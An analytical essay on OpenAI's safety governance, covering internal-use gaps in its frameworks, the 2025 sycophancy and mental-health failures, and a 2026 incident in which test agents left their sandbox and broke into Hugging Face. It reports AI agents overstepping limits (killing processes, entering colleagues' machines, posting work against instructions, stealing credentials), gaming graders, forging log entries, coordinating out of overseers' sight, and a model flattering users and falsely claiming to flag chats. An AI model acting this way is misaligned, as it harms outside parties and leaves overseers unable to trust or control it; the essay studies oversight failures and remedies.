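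The last row is the most surprising because widespread internal use makes an accident more likely, but under the framework it matters only in combination with hacking ability. OpenAI also doesn't define "large-scale", so it could argue that use by twelve researchers doesn't qualify, even if the model were High in cybersecurity.

Security standards wouldn't help much either. They mostly protect a model from theft and misuse, although tighter access limits might have kept this model away from the other team's files. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively argues that a High self-improvement rating should trigger safeguards against misalignment during internal use. That would suit this case well, because a lab is most likely to leave a model running on its own systems when the model is good at AI research.

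If the model were rated High in any category, the lab might also have to produce the misalignment report that OpenAI plans for autonomous models. The lab would first have to establish that the model was autonomous, and according to the same commentary, it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI will measure that. Oddly, the framework is clearer about the role of a lack of autonomy, since a lab can use tests showing that a model can't act alone as part of its argument that the model is safe.

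The 2026 framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. The imaginary model used valid credentials and hid nothing, so this framework probably doesn't cover it either. Neither framework clearly requires the lab to test the model over five days, limit how long it runs unattended, or name someone who must approve its use.

### What happened with a real one

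OpenAI's long-running model shows that the imaginary case is plausible. The company paused staff access to the model and later restored it. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations with new safeguards, its monitor missed some minor misconduct. In one replay, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, searched other running machines and, without a good reason, tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, its commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. That command timed out before it ran.

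OpenAI's low severity rating for these cases is reasonable given how they ended, but the last one did no damage only because the command failed. It is encouraging that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access, but that is a short record of limited use.

The same model showed how hard it can be to keep the work of an internally used model inside the lab. The research result it posted publicly against instructions was an improved method for a contest in training a small language model quickly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later records cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post did no obvious harm and may have helped the contestants, but withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective if it had been dangerous. Rules that apply at release assume the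 lab decides when a model's work reaches the outside world.

### Practice has moved ahead of the rules

In several ways, OpenAI now does more than its frameworks require. Its system card for Astra describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, and monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the safeguards OpenAI set out in November: training without an internet connection, an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and a way to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

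These measures would help with the five-day model. An evaluation before internal use might reveal that it deletes things carelessly, and someone who noticed the deletions could stop it quickly. The measures also address much of the complaint that OpenAI only examines models when it is about to release them.

OpenAI has to publish material changes to the 2026 framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It has made no similar promise about practices it describes in a blog post or system card, so it could quietly relax one of them when a deadline approached.

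Safeguards that depend on a model's rating can also move work to models without that rating. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by another 59% in a week. Computing power for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that restricted computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". This is fine if the other models are safer, but a model just below every threshold, like the one in the imaginary lab, is an obvious place to send the work.

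### Is it enough to track the other capabilities?

OpenAI could reply that autonomy isn't dangerous by itself. A model that works alone for a week but is mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research can't do much damage, and one that is good at any of them will reach a threshold that triggers safeguards, as Astra did. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this view. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a High-level threat, and under cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that a model with both autonomy and hacking skill could get around the controls it relies on for all its other risks. A short list of categories also lets a small team test each one properly.

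But OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication doesn't fit this view. It describes a model that causes severe harm "without also utilizing" the capabilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that rented servers, opened accounts and ran thousands of small frauds might qualify. It would need patience and fluent writing more than hacking skill, and OpenAI has also stopped tracking persuasion.

Autonomy can also make a modest ability dangerous through repetition. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts to break into poorly defended systems. A person who used it for 20 attempts a week would get in about once every five weeks. If 1,000 copies each made 50 attempts a day without supervision, they would get in about 500 times a day. The High threshold for cybersecurity might cover this model, because it includes models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But one version of the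 threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and the model could score low on a test against those.

The reply is weakest for agents working inside the lab. Hacking skill matters most to someone who starts outside a system, and an internal agent often starts with a researcher's credentials. The model that deleted the safety records, for example, could do so without breaking into anything.

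On the other hand, the Preparedness Framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and deleting some records is far less serious. To cause harm on that scale, an internal agent would probably have to act indirectly, for example by weakening the tests or training of a more dangerous model that the lab later released. That takes more steps than a cyberattack, which may be why OpenAI considers the threat model immature. But labs already give agents work on testing and training models. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the training-run checks that researchers give them, and Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

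## Harm that builds up through ordinary use

An AI model can hurt people without being autonomous. In 2025, some people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day lost touch with reality or became suicidal. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with it. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI has published accounts of two failures from that year, both involving harm that its safety checks mostly didn't test for.

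### The April 2025 update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from training, in which OpenAI rewards answers based on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

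OpenAI's release process had several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| "Vibe checks" | How the model came across to expert staff who spent time with it | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
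| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Severe dangers such as bioweapons, for models that might be at the frontier | None published |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version | Users liked it |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company's rules for model behavior already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI did have some tests for false statements and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

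OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few experts' impressions. It released the update because the people who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Users immediately complained about the flattery. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, two days after completing the release, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

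Accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, a team had noticed the danger but lacked the authority to stop the release.

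Some harm may even have counted as success in the A/B test. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 35 people in a trial of 50,000. If the model encouraged their delusions, some might have rated it highly and come back every day, which would have slightly improved the update's results.

Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. That version dated from March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

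### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August.

Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said the software it used to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

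A test that grades one answer to one question about suicide can't detect this kind of weakening, which OpenAI later also found in its long-running model. The statement doesn't establish what caused any particular death. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment while the courts examine the facts. A California court has coordinated several of these cases into one proceeding.

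### Why the harm fitted no team

GPT-4o was already in use, so under a division by time horizon, the harm from its agreeing with users belonged to Safety Systems. But on Madry's account, that team dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, and most of the affected users meant no harm. Preparedness looked for catastrophic capabilities, but GPT-4o needed no special ability to agree with people, and the known deaths were far below the thousands that the team's framework set as its threshold for severe harm. Superalignment had worked on systems much more capable than GPT-4o, and OpenAI had dissolved it in 2024.

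OpenAI had also stopped tracking persuasion that month. Continuing to track it probably wouldn't have helped, because persuasion tests measure whether a model can change someone's mind, while a sycophantic model agrees with what people already think.

Monitoring after release also focused on malicious people. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By August, OpenAI was sending conversations to human reviewers when it detected that a user planned to harm others.

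Some users thought that someone was monitoring their conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a user named Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, knew that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but found its claims so convincing that he wondered if he was mistaken.

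Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, has said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, some of the company's staff worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide AI companions and whose users often became attached to them. Krueger tested how the technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing answers.

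OpenAI also had evidence of its own by early 2025. With researchers at MIT, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. Still, the finding led the researchers to suggest reminding users to take breaks during very long sessions.

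According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for the reminders, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The researchers had a measurement and a simple remedy but no clear way to get the remedy into the product, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August, when it also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

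### How it gained an owner

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. In June, Johannes Heidecke, then head of Safety Systems, told staff what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan that included parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering.

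The clearest change came on October 27, 2025, when OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The company already tested for suicide and self-harm. It also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, with help from more than 170 clinicians.

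OpenAI published estimates of how common these conversations were and how much its latest update had helped. The third column below applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
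| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. They also include people who would have been unwell even if they had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially, because small differences in measuring such rare conversations greatly affect the results.

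The clinicians' results are less impressive than the others. They found that, in deliberately difficult conversations, the new model still gave undesired responses at roughly half to three-fifths of GPT-4o's rate. These answers are hard to judge even for experts, who agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also ran its new tests on the August version of GPT-5, which it had released before the tests existed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August model gave acceptable answers in 27% of the mental health cases and 51% of those on emotional reliance, compared with 93% and 98% for the October model. OpenAI had chosen cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores don't mean that most distressed users got bad answers. The gains show that OpenAI could improve a great deal within two months once it had decided what to measure.

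Long conversations were harder to fix. OpenAI estimated in October that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations. That month, Nina Vasan's Stanford lab tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, a child safety group. Vasan found it better than GPT-4o but unable to detect harmful patterns over many exchanges.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further step taken in May 2026, when a separate model began writing short notes about serious warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time in later conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The work covered only acute dangers. It didn't include emotional reliance, where tracking over time might help even more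 because reliance can take months to develop.

### Could the new tests stop a release?

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 two weeks after announcing the new tests. One version, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse on both than the model it replaced. It scored 88% on mental health, down from 94%, and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The share of difficult cases it failed therefore roughly doubled for mental health and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

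There was a reasonable case for releasing the model anyway. Early data from real use suggested, with low confidence, that it did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, and it was still well ahead of the August version. But OpenAI didn't publish a minimum score for release, so it is hard to know whether these tests can block a launch or only inform the decision.

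Responsibility for the risk is also unclear. Safety Systems did much of the work in 2025, but that December OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a role that SiliconANGLE said had no dedicated permanent holder. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Altman linked the job to harms including those to users' mental health. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* quoted Altman as saying that the company had seen "a preview" of AI's effect on mental health in 2025. Yet the Preparedness Framework has no category for mental health, and OpenAI reports its new tests in this area separately, under baseline safety.

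OpenAI's handling of emotional reliance now does well on two of the four tests of ownership, because the company has described how the harm looks in practice and measures it before each release. It does less well on the other two, because OpenAI has not publicly named one responsible person or said what result would stop a launch. Staffing may also be a problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

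Common Sense Media reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Commercial pressure or a missing test

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the April update. The share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company, and the update did well on it. The pressure continued after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. No direct evidence shows that this goal led to GPT-5.1's lower scores.

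Eight US states made a stronger accusation when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states present sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. The courts have not ruled on this, and OpenAI says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention. The postmortem is consistent with a less sinister explanation, in which the company mistook users' approval for evidence that the model was good for them. In either case, dividing the teams differently would have helped only if it gave someone the power to overrule decisions based on good usage figures.

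The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI could have had its own without reorganizing. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI still lacked a test three years later, when it had written rules against sycophancy and had researchers studying it. Part of the reason seems to be that nobody was responsible for turning that research into a release test. That is a gap in ownership, though it lay more between research and product work than between time horizons.

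David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, blames the company's reliance on trial and error. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that releasing products and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". Both failures of 2025 fit his argument. OpenAI has tried to find problems sooner by having AI judges search millions of conversations for faults. It says some of the faults they found seemed imperceptible to users. These searches could reveal a harm before anyone has written a test for it, but someone still has to decide that the harm matters.

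The 2025 failures are good evidence that a harm can lack an effective owner even when a lab's staff know about it. But they are weak evidence that dividing work by time horizon was the cause, because a team for current models existed and defined danger too narrowly.

That changed only after users wrote to Altman, reporters traced individual cases, and a family went to court. Gradual disempowerment may never lead to a lawsuit, because a person who has lost a little influence over society, along with everyone else, would find it hard to show that a particular model was responsible.

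## The Hugging Face incident: who noticed, and who could act

Some OpenAI staff noticed the sycophancy problem before the release, and some also saw warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the company's tests left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One group of employees had seen related misbehavior by agents more than six weeks earlier, and others had investigated twice since then. OpenAI gave the dates of these warnings in its technical report of August 26, so we can ask who knew about the problem at each point and who could have stopped it.

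### Six weeks of warnings

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without open access to the internet. OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared server so that agents could install software. On May 12, agents in training runs began using the same server to leave messages for one another. In the first message, an agent asked for a missing file.

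| Date | Who noticed | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team that OpenAI doesn't name | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say |
| June 27 | On-call responders, after a security alert | Agents in ExploitGym were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
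| July 5 | Incident responders, after the server crashed | An intruder had administrator-level control of the server | Took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Whoever approved the restart | Responders had rebuilt the server and closed the known flaw | Resumed the tests |
| July 17 | Staff who had read Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
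| July 19 | Responders, after another security alert | Someone was using the server's credentials in unusual ways | Began stopping the tests that day |
| July 20 | Responders | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

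OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by luck. The alert of July 19 came eight days after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there would have been no alert. OpenAI would probably have found out anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. But on July 17, OpenAI was still asking about the break-in as a possible victim.

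### What the leaders didn't know

OpenAI says that in early July the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". One team may well have failed to tell another about the board in May, but OpenAI hasn't said which team saw it, whom that team told, or whether anyone on the team thought the matter was serious.

The events of June 27 fit this explanation less well, because the people who found the message board that day were incident responders. The leaders of incident response still didn't know about it eight days later, so information was lost within the response process as well as on the way to it.

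OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly on how much the company was to blame. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, says they "should have", and admits that weaknesses in escalating early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report more bluntly, saying it showed that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

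The responders on June 27 may have concluded that the test was working, since a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts they handled that summer. If there were hundreds and nearly all turned out to be harmless, letting the test continue was more reasonable than it now seems. Still, ExploitGym gives each agent one program to attack, and that task doesn't involve passing messages to agents in other sandboxes.

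OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its Frontier Governance Framework, published within days of the May observation, has a section on detecting, triaging and responding to critical safety incidents. But the people who saw the warnings either didn't use these procedures or used them without stopping the tests.

### Repairing the server but not the model

The response of July 5 was quick and competent by the ordinary standards of computer security. Responders took the server offline the same day, fixed the flaw that had given the intruder control, and reported it to the software's maker. This might have been enough if the intruder had been a human hacker somewhere else.

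In this case, however, the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to launch many more. The model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when agents used the message board. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not change what the model had learned. Within a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet and had begun building a new message board.

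An alignment researcher might have asked why agents with separate tasks were helping one another, and whether they would do it again on a clean server. Those questions could have delayed the restart, though two days may have been too short to answer them. OpenAI didn't work out how training had encouraged the behavior until after the attack.

OpenAI later wrote that such behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" and concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In July, it had treated the problem almost entirely as one of security.

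A second divide separated research from products. Models that customers use come with instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI ran these tests without those safeguards. After the incident, it found that ChatGPT's standard setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

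OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of these protections. It wanted to know the most its models could do, and a test with every safeguard in place would have underestimated that. This reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can watch an agent without lowering its score. OpenAI says it was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. But it did not run these monitors on the tests that led to the attack.

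OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting the same behavior. A day's warning would have been valuable, but employees had seen a message board 46 days before the break-in, and an automated alert on June 27 had not been enough to stop the test.

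### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, learned in six days at the company.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

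The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test so that they could cheat. They believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers that would have earned full marks, so the attack could not improve their scores.

Many agents recognized that they were going beyond their task, and some refused to take part, including one that described what was happening as "clearly unethical". Others argued against particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. None of the examples that OpenAI published in August shows an agent alerting a person. The company now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, which should help. A way for agents to tell staff what other agents are doing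 would also be useful, but it isn't among the remedies OpenAI listed.

OpenAI saw no tampering that altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found false entries made by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these entries were small, obvious experiments. The two findings may concern different records, but they matter for any plan that depends on monitoring, because responders need accurate records to act on.

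### How independent the investigation was

METR and Redwood took no payment for the work, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not vouch for it. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, including one it had asked them to add. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

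Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. Wijk and colleagues give the official starting date as June 26, but they saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, so they could say very little about the weeks when OpenAI's staff had their best chances to prevent the attack.

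The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, though they found no specific case.

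METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgment calls but stand by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit because it invited them back twice and gave them far more data after they pointed out gaps in what they had received.

None of this casts much doubt on the scale of the attack, but it matters more for the question of who knew what. OpenAI's investigation process, safeguards and planned remedies were all outside the agreed scope, so the account of what employees noticed in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI alone.

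A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The NTSB can examine an airline's management as well as the wreckage. An investigator with similar powers could ask the team that saw the message board in May whom they told.

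### New rules on who must act

In the technical report, OpenAI promised "clear visibility and ownership" for safety, security and alignment concerns. It plans to add a protocol for misalignment to its existing incident response plan, with four parts:

1. Triggers that determine when staff must escalate a problem, depending on how severe it is. Examples include agents trying to get around a boundary or coordinating across separate runs without permission.
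2. A process for passing on warnings, whether they come from a monitor or an employee.
3. A list of the teams that must take part in the response, including security and safety staff.
4. Decision rights, which establish who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart.

These are sensible answers to what went wrong. The May observation would have met both example triggers, so the team that made it would have had to tell someone. The third part would probably have brought alignment staff into the response on July 5. The fourth would have made someone responsible for the decision to restart, but that person would still have needed to hear about the earlier warnings.

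OpenAI has also made pausing the default when responders are unsure about the most severe alerts from its monitors. The people it pages should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the default was to let the test continue. The new rule would have called for a pause, because responders had confirmed that agents were misusing the server and so couldn't have called the alert false. But the rule might not have applied, since the alert came from a security tool rather than a monitor, and OpenAI might not have put a message board in the most severe class.

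The timing of events on July 19 suggests what the rule could achieve. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and adding the 30 minutes for a decision makes an hour. If responders had met that standard, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, about 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

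An hour is still a long time for agents that work this fast. On July 11, the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first extracting information from its servers. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut down activity without waiting for a person.

### What had changed by December 2026

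In August, OpenAI listed the protocol under "Changes made" but described most of it as planned. It had made more progress on monitoring, which it had begun requiring for training runs and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It had also connected its monitors to a system that pages researchers and security engineers.

In September, OpenAI began publishing its findings, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. That process could have helped the team that saw the message board in May, if someone with authority read what the team reported.

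*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the review began on July 21. A week after the report, OpenAI said that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as Astra. The report's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August statement that it had monitored many of its frontier training runs before the incident, unless the report and the statement were describing different systems.

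The 35-second cutoff that OpenAI described in November solves a technical part of the problem, since responders on July 19 had to shut down many tests at once. It doesn't settle who may order a cutoff or what evidence they need first.

OpenAI included incident response in its overview of frontier risk that month, but it doesn't appear to have published the protocol itself, including the severity levels and who has the authority to make each decision. It has reason to keep some of this private, since a model that learned the exact triggers might avoid them. Publishing the job titles of those who can stop a run would carry little of that risk and let outsiders check whether the roles still exist after the next reorganization.

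### Poor communication or a gap in ownership?

The simplest explanation is that people didn't talk to each other enough. Large organizations often lose information, and a team busy with its own experiments may have mentioned the message board to a colleague and moved on. If that is all that happened, OpenAI mainly needs a good way to report problems and a habit of using it, and doesn't need to change who is responsible for what.

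This explanation fits May well. The team had also seen forbidden internet access, which is a security matter under almost any division of work, so deciding whom to tell shouldn't have been hard. On June 27, though, responders already knew about the message board and still advised that the test could continue. More communication would have helped only if it had reached someone who considered cooperation between agents a reason to stop.

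It isn't clear that anyone was responsible for deciding whether the first message board was a reason to stop the tests. The agents had set it up using access that OpenAI had given them, so a security engineer might reasonably have seen no break-in to report. An alignment researcher might have seen it as an interesting example of unexpected behavior to study when there was time. Both would have been doing their jobs, but the tests would have continued.

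Of the four tests of ownership, authority was not the weakest point. Responders could take a server offline within hours on July 5, and they blocked ExploitGym completely on July 20. But they seem to have lacked a threat model in which agents from separate tests work together, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors where this was happening, so the people who could act didn't know when to. OpenAI's promise to clarify decision rights suggests that some of their authority was also uncertain, particularly over restarts.

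Poor communication therefore seems the best explanation for what happened in May. For the June 27 decision, unclear responsibility seems a somewhat better explanation than poor communication. Ordinary misjudgment could also explain that decision, and OpenAI has published too little about it to rule that out.

None of these explanations depends on time horizons. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team two years earlier. The teams it says must now work together are alignment, safety, security and post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training. These teams are divided by function, and all of them were dealing with models that already existed.

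The incident has a weaker connection to time horizons. OpenAI's protections were strongest for the models that customers were using and weaker for research models. A lab that put one team in charge of current products and another in charge of future systems could easily leave the same gap, because an unreleased model under test is neither a current product nor a future system. OpenAI also says that it designed the sandbox around its understanding of the threat at the time, and it seems to have expected agents this capable to arrive later than they did. A lab could have made that forecasting mistake however it arranged its teams.

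## What happens to a risk when its team is dissolved

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a July 10 Wired report that OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams under one executive. The next day, OpenAI's agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers during a break-in. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team by the end of the month, but OpenAI denies this. The merger probably didn't cause the break-in, since staff had been missing warnings since May. But it was at least the fourth time in just over two years that OpenAI had moved the people responsible for a group of risks.

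It is usually easy to find out where a dissolved team's members went. It is harder to tell what happened to their work, because researchers who join a new team mostly work on its problems, and a company has little reason to announce that it has stopped working on a question.

### Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year project, when both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike explained his departure publicly. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported that his disagreements with the company had reached a breaking point and that he wanted "cultural change" there. Lawfare quotes him as saying that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had earlier promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time. According to The Obsolete Newsletter,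 Fortune later reported that the team never received that share.

The evidence doesn't fully support Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. A team built around two people is hard to keep together when both leave in the same month, and OpenAI kept its Preparedness team running. The shortage of computing power is better evidence of neglect than the dissolution, because it came before the departures.

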